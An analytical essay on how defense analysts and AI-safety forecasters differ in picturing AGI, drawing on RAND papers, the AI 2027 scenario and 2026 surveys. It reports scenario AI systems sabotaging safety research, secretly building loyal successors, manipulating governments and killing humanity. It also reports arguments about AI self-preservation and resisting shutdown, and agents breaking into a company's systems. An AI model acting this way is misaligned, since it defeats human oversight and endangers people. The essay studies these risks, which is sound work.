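# Why defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters imagine AGI differently

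## The two communities and their two pictures of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. Two groups write in detail about what would happen if someone built it. Defense analysts assess threats to states, and they work in defense ministries, intelligence agencies, security think tanks and university departments of security studies. AI-safety forecasters try to predict how and when advanced AI will arrive, mainly because they worry that it could escape human control or cause a global catastrophe. Both groups watch the same companies, but they tend to see different actors as central and to worry about different outcomes.

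The disagreement between the two communities is easy to exaggerate. Surveys from 2026 put their expected dates for AGI close together, and people and money move between them. They differ more clearly in what they imagine happening as AGI approaches, as two documents from early 2025 show. In February, RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, published a list of five national security problems by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. In April, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional AI company almost month by month.

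### Terms

Writers on AGI define it differently. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* uses the term for human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks, which covers everything from a competent digital colleague to a machine that outclasses every living scientist. AI-safety forecasters usually split this range and keep a separate word, superintelligence, for AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. (The AI Futures Project's definition requires superiority at every cognitive task.) The distinction matters to forecasters because much of the danger they foresee lies in a fast passage from the lower stage to the higher one. A third approach avoids comparison with humans. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) found test scores a poor guide to strategic risk and preferred to ask whether a system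 could automate much of research and development, work alone over long periods, or shape military outcomes.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Misalignment need not lead to loss of control. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned, but anyone can still switch it off. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio explains how one could lead to the other. He argues that an autonomous system with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if the system keeps running, so a drive toward self-preservation could emerge even if nobody asked for it. A capable system with such a drive would have reason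 to copy itself, influence people and make itself hard to turn off.

Realism here means the school of international relations that explains state behavior as the pursuit of security and power in a world with no authority above states. When a powerful new technology appears, a realist will ask which state will get it first and how other states will respond.

### Who belongs to each community

RAND is a good example of how defense analysts study AGI. It began a dedicated initiative in December 2023, and Mitre and Predd describe a staff of technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional experts whose guiding question is how the U.S. government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. Mitre and Predd decline to predict when AGI will arrive, but they consider human-level AI technically credible and think it reckless to plan as if it were not.

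Mitre's career is close to the classic pattern. He holds degrees in law and business, spent over a decade in the Department of Defense and directed the writing of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, according to the speaker biography in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Political science is another common route into the field. Political scientists such as James Fearon and Sarah Kreps contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues edited for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. But Predd, Mitre's co-author on the five problems, is a senior engineer, according to The Trajectory's *RAND’s Joel Predd*, so not every defense analyst fits the stereotype of a student of diplomacy.

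These analysts' work resembles that of a planning staff. For instance, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises Washington to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its long-term options open. It presents this as an alternative to both winning the race and slowing it. Analysts also regularly use crisis games, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format, in which players face an acute security or economic crisis that also marks a step toward transformative AI, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through it.

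The AI Futures Project is much smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it, and his co-authors on the scenario came mostly from AI research and related organizations. Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups to work on controlling advanced AI. Romeo Dean was finishing a joint bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at Harvard. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, had studied how easily small changes to an input can fool AI systems. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text for a general audience and described the team in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Computer science, mathematics and philosophy are familiar backgrounds in this community, though these few biographies are too small a sample to establish how common each is on either side.

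AI-safety forecasters typically produce predictions with specific dates. The scenario came with separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals and the speed of progress, so that readers could later check who had been right.

### RAND's five problems

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) presented the list to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. He opened by asking what the government would do if a leading AI lab announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans.

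The first problem on the list is the "wonder weapon", a sudden capability that gives its owner a decisive lead. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate with one of its own. A slower danger is a systemic shift in national power. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. AGI might favor hiding forces over searching for them, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones, and the states that reorganized fastest would gain.

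The third problem is that AGI could help people outside governments make dangerous weapons, acting as a "malicious mentor" that walks a non-expert through the steps. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is far from being able to build one, but he adds that advances in other fields are lowering the practical barriers and that AI agents might do some of the tasks themselves.

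The fourth problem is that an AI system with advanced programming skills might break out of its confinement, operate across the internet and make consequential decisions that nobody authorized. In the extreme case, it would resist attempts to turn it off.

Instability comes last, and it can arise even if AGI does not exist. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a first-mover advantage may arm or even strike. This is a form of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and provoke a response.

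Mitre does not rank the five problems or assign them probabilities. In the talk that SMA summarized, he warns that progress on one can make another worse. Bengio gives the example that racing to reach AGI before an adversary could raise the risk of an AI that escapes human control.

### The story of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems especially good at AI research, because automating that research would let it move faster than everyone else. By early 2026 the company is making algorithmic progress 50% faster than it otherwise would. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Overall algorithmic progress is only four times faster, because other bottlenecks remain. By September, a successor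 called Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. This is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

In the scenario, Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training aimed at honesty, but it could distinguish honest answers from those that merely looked honest only on a narrow range of checkable questions. The first clue comes when OpenBrain uses the older Agent-3 to test Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise makes copies of Agent-4 better at some safety research, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. The company's human safety researchers learn of this afterwards and circulate a memo of concern.

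In the story, Chinese spies steal an earlier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) in February 2027, and by autumn the leading Chinese project is two months behind. When researchers ask to shut Agent-4 down, less worried colleagues answer that a pause would give China the lead. A joint committee of company executives and government officials has to decide.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4. American and Chinese AI systems persuade their militaries to begin a huge arms buildup, then negotiate a peace whose real terms favor the AI systems. In mid-2030 the resulting AI releases biological weapons and wipes out humanity. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, the company shuts off Agent-4, and its researchers rebuild from models whose reasoning they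 can read. Humans keep control, but a small group of executives and officials holds an alarming amount of power.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend either path. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Where the pictures differ and where they overlap

| | RAND's list (Mitre) | The scenario (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
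|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Mainly states and their militaries; also companies, non-experts seeking weapons and, in one problem of the five, an AI | One leading AI company, its AI systems, the White House and China |
| What the danger is | A decisive military disadvantage, mass-casualty weapons in more hands, an AI beyond control, war by miscalculation | AI systems with goals of their own take power and, in one ending, kill humanity |
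| What drives events | Competition between states, including guesses about what rivals can do | Automated AI research, under the pressure of a race with China |

Some of this contrast arises because a list can present several dangers side by side, while a story has to follow one path at a time. All five of RAND's problems occur in *AI 2027*. Officials value an early model as a cyberweapon, military power shifts toward whoever has more AI, outside testers find that a public model could guide amateurs to a bioweapon, and both governments consider attacks on the other side's computing supply. But while Mitre treats an uncontrolled AI as one contingency among several, in the scenario the other dangers contribute to it, because the race becomes the reason not to stop and the arms buildup gives the AI its factories and weapons.

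In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, defense officials in August 2027 worry about nuclear deterrence and crippling cyberattacks, while a much smaller group drafts a plan for an AI that goes rogue. The intelligence agencies mostly fear that such an AI would ally with a foreign adversary. This is how AI-safety forecasters expected defense analysts to think, but it is a little unfair to RAND. In remarks that accompany his testimony, Mitre names both loss of control and a Chinese technological surprise as contingencies that need plans in advance. His written source on loss of control is Senate testimony by Bengio. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four games in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026)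 argues that humanity needs both a way for people to live alongside AI with meaningful agency and a security order stable enough to let them build that way of life.

The AI-safety community also engages with defense institutions and borrows from them. Bengio wrote his paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a national security forum, and listed AI beyond human control alongside adversaries with AGI. The AI Futures Project grades OpenBrain's defenses on RAND's scale of security levels, and Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, which Larsen promoted in July 2026, for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in effect an arms-control proposal. The donors listed in a report from RAND's AGI center include Open Philanthropy and other philanthropies that also fund AI-safety work.

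So the difference to explain is one of emphasis, between groups that already read each other's work and sometimes hire each other's members. There are four proposed causes. Professional training may direct attention, so that people who study wars look for rival states while people who have trained neural networks look for what the training did to the model. The groups may have different information, because some defense analysts see secret intelligence on foreign governments and some AI-safety forecasters hear what company staff know about unreleased systems. Each group may also write for its readers, and senators and generals can act on different dangers than AI researchers can. Finally, some errors may do more harm to a person's career or funding than others, which would push each group toward the forecasts that are safest for its members to make.

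A rival explanation is a selection effect, in which people join or stay in a community because of what they already believe, rather than the community shaping their beliefs. Kokotajlo fits this explanation fairly well, because he published a detailed scenario of AI progress in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Mitre's long Pentagon career came before his work on AGI at RAND, so training and professional habit had plenty of time to shape his thinking first. Two biographies cannot settle the question. Better evidence would be a record of what many people in each community thought about AGI before they joined.

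## Where the two communities differ in surveys of 2026

Two documents and a handful of biographies are thin evidence of what most defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters believe. Surveys are better evidence, and several organizations ran them in 2026. The results are fairly good evidence that the two communities expect AGI at almost the same time. The communities also seem to disagree about how much harm AGI would do and which threats would come first, but this is harder to establish because the organizers asked each community different questions.

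### The two main surveys

On the defense side, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Respondents answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They include retired generals and former under secretaries, and 87 percent work or once worked for the U.S. government, with a median of ten years' service. Almost half of those with government experience had served in the Department of Defense and about a fifth in the intelligence agencies. More respondents named technology policy as their main expertise (55 percent) than defense (35 percent), so not all of them are defense analysts in a narrow sense.

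On the AI-safety side, the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled their guests in February 2026. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The organizers considered the guests leaders and key thinkers in the field, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Many of them run organizations or work on policy, so not all are professional forecasters either.

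| | Practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI-safety leaders at the summit | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | Roughly |
| Median year | 2032 | 2033 | Yes, to within a few years |
| Loss of control | Median 33% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 25% chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | No |
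| Mass death | 26% of respondents see at least a 10% chance that AI kills over 10 million people before 2050; most put extinction within 50 years below 1% | No separate question | Only loosely |
| Threats | 72% put adversarial misuse among the top three | No ranking, only a question about where to add resources | No |

### Dates

The practitioners expected AGI slightly sooner than the AI-safety leaders did. Among practitioners, 63 percent gave a best guess of 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier. Among the safety leaders, 73 percent put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at 50 percent or more.

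The definitions differ mainly over physical work. An AI that knew everything a master plumber knows could satisfy IST's definition, but the summit's definition also requires a machine that can do the repairs for less than the plumber charges. Several safety leaders said that the need for robots made their forecasts later, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. If the others had shifted by as much, their median would have been between 2030 and 2032.

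The safety leaders also answered at least two months before the first practitioners did, in a year when opinions were changing quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that every forecaster it tracks who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Both corrections suggest that the safety leaders did expect AGI sooner than the practitioners, but by a few years at most.

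The difference between the two communities is small compared with the disagreement inside each. The middle half of the safety leaders gave years from 2031 to 2036, and individual answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. One in five practitioners did not expect AGI by 2035.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also asked each practitioner for the years by which AGI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST's press release for the survey, reports a median year of 2040 for 90 percent confidence. This figure should be treated with some caution because 17 of the 111 practitioners gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent year that fell after the 50 percent year. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept their middle estimates and dropped the other two.

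A third group expected AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and from superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) who answered the same questions. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

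The experts also gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. Multiplying that by the 80 percent chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20 percent. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. The median practitioner was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040. So on dates, practitioners and AI-safety leaders are much closer to each other than either group is to this panel.

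Some of that distance comes from the panel's demanding definition. AGI had to be a commercial product that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expected AGI in 2040 but thought colleagues would take years to agree should have given a later year. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objects to a related question, which asked what share of panelists would choose a given scenario. The institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenario, although a panelist can be sure that 30 percent of colleagues will choose a scenario without thinking it 30 percent likely. The AGI question avoids this mistake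 because it asks directly for a probability, though that probability still concerns the panel's opinion.

The definition probably does not explain everything. The same experts thought it as likely as not that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. That is not an especially slow forecast, but their median date for AGI is two decades later. AI-safety forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion would dispute that gap in particular. Some evidence also suggests that the experts were too cautious about the near term. Their median forecast for the longest software task AI could do at that success rate by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

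Practitioners and safety forecasters may disagree more about what happens after AGI. The practitioners' median date for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038. Twenty of them thought this would never happen, and nearly all the others expected it within ten years of AGI. In *AI 2027*, the transition takes months. The difference matters for planning a response, because a government can pass laws and negotiate treaties in five years but can do little in five months. However, the summit's organizers did not ask about this difference, and one scenario cannot show what AI-safety forecasters in general expect.

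### Loss of control and catastrophe

At first sight, the practitioners seem more worried about losing control than the AI-safety leaders. Their median probability was higher (33 percent against 25 percent) and covered ten years rather than about 75.

However, the two questions describe very different events. "Outside human control" could cover a single AI agent that escapes from a test, copies itself onto rented servers and takes its developer a month to track down. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity as a whole loses its say over the future for good. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release narrows the difference by describing an AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it." If the practitioners had this in mind, they were imagining something fairly close to what worries the safety leaders.

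The respondents' other answers make it doubtful that they saw a one-in-three chance of permanently losing control of AI within a decade. IST also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 40 percent of respondents put this at 5 percent or more, and a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. To hold all these views, they would have to believe that an AI permanently beyond human control would probably leave almost everyone alive. Some may believe that, but it is at least as likely that many of them pictured a smaller and more local loss of control.

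Some public statements about the survey make the practitioners sound surer than they were. Their median probability that AI would escape human control was 33 percent, which is alarming, but someone who gives that estimate still expects humans to stay in control. In the press release, this became a claim that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

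The same caution applies to the survey's most striking result, that 61 percent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they found acceptable. That percentage covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111 respondents. Roughly a quarter of those who answered the acceptable-risk question said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

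The two groups seem furthest apart on extinction. All 59 safety leaders put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent or more, and nine put it at 70 percent or more. Most practitioners put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. Part of this gap comes from the wording, since the safety leaders were considering a longer period and a broader outcome. One of them put extinction itself below 10 percent and thought disempowerment was the larger part of the risk. But wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The median safety leader's estimate was 25 percent, and at least 24 of those percentage points would have to be disempowerment without extinction to match most practitioners' view of extinction. This is possible, but it would be surprising, because in one ending of the safety community's best-known scenario, AI kills everyone.

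The two communities probably differ about severity, although nobody can say by how much until someone asks both about extinction and disempowerment in separate questions. But about a quarter of the practitioners saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, a view that would not have been unusual at the summit.

### Which threats come first

When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the top three threats from AI to U.S. national security, 72 percent of practitioners included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation followed at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39 percent. On a separate question about military AI, the leading worry was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders could follow.

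This is roughly what one would expect from Mitre's list of five problems. But the question encouraged that answer. People asked about threats to one country naturally think of that country's enemies, and an AI that disempowers all of humanity doesn't fit that category well. Every respondent also saw the options in the same order, which can favor the earlier ones.

The summit's organizers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They did not ask for a ranking of threats. Preventing AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, got the strongest support. It scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Preventing takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

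AI-safety leaders may still worry about misaligned AI, since a person can consider a problem the most important in the world and want the next dollar to go to something fewer people are working on. The average also hides a split, because safety leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward less.

Still, both groups worry a good deal about what people will do with AI, so the result does not support a simple division between defense analysts who fear people and AI-safety forecasters who fear machines. The groups may disagree mostly about which people to fear. Practitioners emphasized adversaries. One safety leader wanted fewer of the community's resources to go to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security institutions would probably deal with it. This person worried more about authoritarian takeover, and thought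 it was more likely to come from those same institutions. A single comment proves little about the community, but it points to a disagreement that neither survey could measure. An American official and an AI-safety researcher could both call "misuse of AI by a government" their greatest fear and have different governments in mind.

The practitioners also shared some preferences usually associated with AI safety. Only 10 percent would prioritize developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, as AGI would most likely be. Thirty-two percent leaned toward safety over speed and 29 percent toward speed over safety, while 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

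### What foreign policy experts were asked

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed a broader group between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, though 119 respondents answered only the first two sections. Among those who gave their profession, 28 percent worked in international relations or security studies and 17 percent in AI or computer science.

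CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* cannot be used to compare dates or risks, because it has no question about when AGI will arrive or about the probability of extinction or any other catastrophe. It asks how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, how well countries will coordinate their rules and who will set global standards. Loss of human control over AI appears mainly as autonomous weapons, one of four possible sources of escalation between states. The survey thus presents loss of control as a possible cause of war, while an AI-safety forecaster would treat it as a disaster in its own right. This framing shows how the danger looks from within foreign policy, though it reflects the design of the questions more than the views of the 362 respondents.

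In a survey relevant to AI-safety forecasts, Brandt and Segal found that 46 percent of respondents expected two or three actors to control the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected the ability to build it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Very few chose a position near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest in a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, that one camp expects better AI to keep requiring enormous computing power, which few can afford, and the other expects technical advances to make better AI cheap.

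*AI 2027* is set in the first of these worlds. If the 54 percent are right, a pause by the leading company or a slowdown agreed between the United States and China would achieve much less than it does in the scenario. The foreign policy experts were closer to the scenario on corporate power. Three quarters of them expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 percent thought the leading AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most.

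### How the samples affect the gap

IST recruited practitioners through professional networks and recommendations. It sent 350 invitations, and fewer than a third led to a completed survey. Of the participants, 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who regard AI as an important policy issue.

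The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. There is no sign that this support changed anyone's answers, and IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but the support may have influenced which topics the survey covered. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing than others to spend half an hour or more on a survey about it.

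These biases most likely make the practitioners look more like AI-safety leaders than the wider defense community would. As a rough check, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) describes an earlier poll, from late 2025, of strategists and foresight experts around the world who were not chosen for their work on AI. According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 58 percent of them expected AGI by 2036, while 80 percent of IST's practitioners expected it by 2035. Some of that difference may come from the months between the two surveys, but the typical officer or diplomat could plausibly expect AGI a few years later than the people who answered IST.

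Timing may also have affected the answers about risk. Tkeshelashvili points out in Mauro that the survey closed just before the news that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Practitioners who answered in May had not seen such a public example of AI agents exceeding their limits and might give a higher probability of losing control today.

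The summit's guest list has the opposite problem, because someone who considered AI takeover a fantasy would have been unlikely to receive an invitation. This makes the median of 25 percent a poor guide to the true danger. It matters less when comparing the two communities, since concern about catastrophe is part of what defines an AI-safety forecaster. A more relevant objection is that the guests came largely from one cluster of AI-safety institutions, as critics in the field complained, so other schools of thought were less represented. Some guests had also read the summit's agenda and its most popular memos before they answered. Several of the memos argued for more work on AI-enabled takeover by humans, which may partly explain why that risk scored high.

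People within each community also disagree with one another, and no correction for sampling removes that disagreement. The middle half of IST practitioners' estimates of the chance of losing control ranged from 15 to 75 percent. In the CFR survey, 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected advanced AI to stay in a few hands, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and older. If professional training or access to secrets explains why defense analysts differ from AI-safety forecasters, that explanation must also allow for this much disagreement among people with similar careers and often the same former employers.

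## What training in international relations and defense planning leads analysts to expect

Professional training may shape what defense analysts expect from AGI, probably through the questions they learn to ask. Students of international relations learn to ask which states a new technology will strengthen, whether it favors attack or defense, and what rival governments will believe about it. These are good questions to ask about AGI, but they all concern what people will do with AI, so an analyst can answer them all without considering whether an AI system might have aims of its own.

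The collection on the AGI race that Mitre and colleagues edited in September 2025 is a good test of this idea because most of its contributors apply the standard tools of their field to AGI and explain their reasoning. They do mostly leave out AI as an actor, except for Miles Brundage, who warns that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems reliably. But they disagree on many other points.

### States as the main actors

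Realists treat states as the main actors in world politics. Companies, terrorists and inventions matter mostly for how they change the balance of power between states. An analyst who sees AGI this way wants to know whether the United States or China will have it first, how long the lead will last and how the other will respond.

Starting with governments is reasonable, since they command armies, and it leads to points a technologist might miss. For instance, Karl Mueller notes in his chapter that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they expected to put it to better use themselves. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private lab. In either case, the race would look quite different from the one in *AI 2027*.

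AI systems with aims of their own get much less attention. Mueller mentions in a footnote that AI might take control of military forces and start wars by itself, but he sets this aside as unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. James Fearon goes through Mitre and Predd's five problems but says he has no considered views on the one about artificial agents. Sarah Kreps rules such agents out by defining AGI as "not an artificial person" but an engine for prediction and planning.

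Part of the explanation is that the editors commissioned papers on how the race to AGI would affect stability between states, and an author who answers that question can reasonably leave others aside. Fearon's remark also reads more like modesty than dismissal. Kreps's definition is harder to defend, because an AI system doesn't need to be a person to have aims in the sense that worries AI-safety forecasters. Bengio argues that almost any long-term goal is enough to lead a system to preserve itself.

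Defense analysts also learn to judge a threat by combining what a rival can do with what it intends. In principle they could judge an AI system the same way, and misalignment can closely resemble hostile intent. But their methods for judging intentions come from studying governments, which have long histories, published doctrines and officials who defect or leak information. A newly trained model has none of these, and it might behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

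### The security dilemma and the years before AGI

Kreps builds her chapter on Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A government that cannot tell whether a neighbor is preparing to attack or to defend itself will assume the worst and arm. In Jervis's account, the problem is most severe when attacking is easier than defending (an offense-defense balance that favors attack) and when preparations for the two look alike. AI makes it especially hard for governments to know what they face. They can count a rival's missiles, but they rarely see the code, data and private computing clusters behind its progress in AI.

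Kreps argues that if uncertainty causes the danger, the worst period is the one before AGI arrives, when everyone knows that something is coming but nobody can measure how close it is. That period could be long, because she expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, though systems with some of its properties may come sooner. She thinks moving through it faster would be safer, provided that governments could follow one another's progress through published tests, computing use and similar signs. AGI might then reduce uncertainty further, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival was likely to interpret a blockade or sanctions.

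The proviso is the weak point in Kreps's argument, because a country in a race has good reason to hide its progress. Kreps acknowledges that a state may fall behind if it opens up and its rival does not. A fast, secret race would keep all the uncertainty she worries about and leave less time to correct mistakes. So her argument supports transparency, and it supports speed only where transparency already exists.

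Her historical example is also awkward, because the United States already had the atomic bomb during the crises she cites over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Those crises suggest that uncertainty about a rival's arsenal and intentions is dangerous, not that the danger passes once the technology arrives.

Fearon also gives a reason to doubt the simulations. There is no real test data for events such as a war between the United States and China, so governments would find it very hard to tell whether an AGI's forecast was excellent or badly misleading. If they could not tell, a shared simulation would do little to calm a crisis.

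Kreps considers that AI errors could compound and cause an escalation, but not that an AI might deliberately slant its forecasts. To an AI-safety forecaster, this is a serious omission, because few positions would be more useful to a misaligned AI than advising two nuclear powers in a crisis. The American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* exploit much the same position when they negotiate a peace that favors themselves.

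### Nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and that much of the fear about who gets it first is therefore misplaced. He starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons changed politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. It could still destroy cities even if AGI made the United States or China vastly richer.

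A country with AGI could escape this situation only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never test under real conditions.

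Small failure rates add up quickly in an operation like this. If a strike took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would work only about 37 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, since a real attacker would build in backups. The defender can make failure more likely with decoys, unpredictable movements and control systems disconnected from outside networks. It could even smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance, bypassing any missile shield.

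Fearon also objects to how people argue about superintelligence. If they can assume any ability that physics allows, they can answer every countermeasure by imagining a cleverer AI, and no policy can ever look adequate. He prefers to look for limits. Even a superintelligence could not predict an attack route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, at least until the general sent the order. A brilliant design for a drone swarm would still require factories and thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

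This argument is strong against the expectation that AGI will produce a "wonder weapon" that decides a war between nuclear powers, but much weaker against the danger that AI-safety forecasters have in mind. Fearon makes an exception for an AGI that could brainwash or extort the people who control a nuclear arsenal, and he is not sure what anyone could do about that. He considers control over the minds of whole populations fanciful. But the AI systems in *AI 2027* need nothing so extreme. They gain influence by being useful, persuade governments to begin an arms buildup and then kill everyone with biological weapons. They never have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which works only against an opponent with something like cities to lose. To reject the scenario, a critic has to argue instead that AI systems would not have such aims or could not win that much trust.

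Fearon expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to biological and chemical weapons, and from propaganda that leaves people unable to trust anyone. He guesses that AGI would favor the defender in conventional war, since attackers have to cross ground where better sensors and targeting can find them. If he is right, AGI would ease the security dilemma in one respect, even if it remained hard to see what a rival was building.

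### Planning against an adversary

A government might believe in a wonder weapon even if Fearon is right that none is coming. Mueller's chapter centers on this gap between belief and reality. He focuses mainly on preventive attack, in which a state strikes a rival's AI program before it can give the rival a decisive advantage. The targets could include data centers, chip factories, power lines and researchers, and the methods could range from missiles to quiet sabotage.

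A government's belief about whether its rival will gain a decisive weapon can determine whether attacking looks worthwhile. Suppose the government puts the probability at q and would lose L if it happened. An attack would bring losses of c, including any from retaliation, and has a chance s of stopping the rival. The government expects to lose q × L if it does nothing and c + (1 − s) × q × L if it attacks, because the attack may fail. Attacking therefore looks worthwhile when s × q × L is greater than c.

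With L = 100, c = 30 and s = 0.5, the government attacks if it puts q above 0.6, whether or not that estimate is correct. Say the real probability is 10 percent, but officials have convinced themselves that it is 70 percent. They attack because they expect it to spare them a loss of 35, which is more than the 30 they expect to lose by attacking. In fact, the attack spares them an average loss of 5, and it may start a war with a nuclear power.

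Mueller describes three broad ways to discourage such an attack. The threatened state can protect its AI program, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival and offer it benefits. The table uses invented numbers to show how each might change the calculation.

| Situation | s | L | c | The government attacks if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 0.60 |
| The rival spreads out and hardens its data centers | 0.35 | 100 | 30 | 0.86 |
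| The rival credibly threatens heavier retaliation | 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 0.90 |
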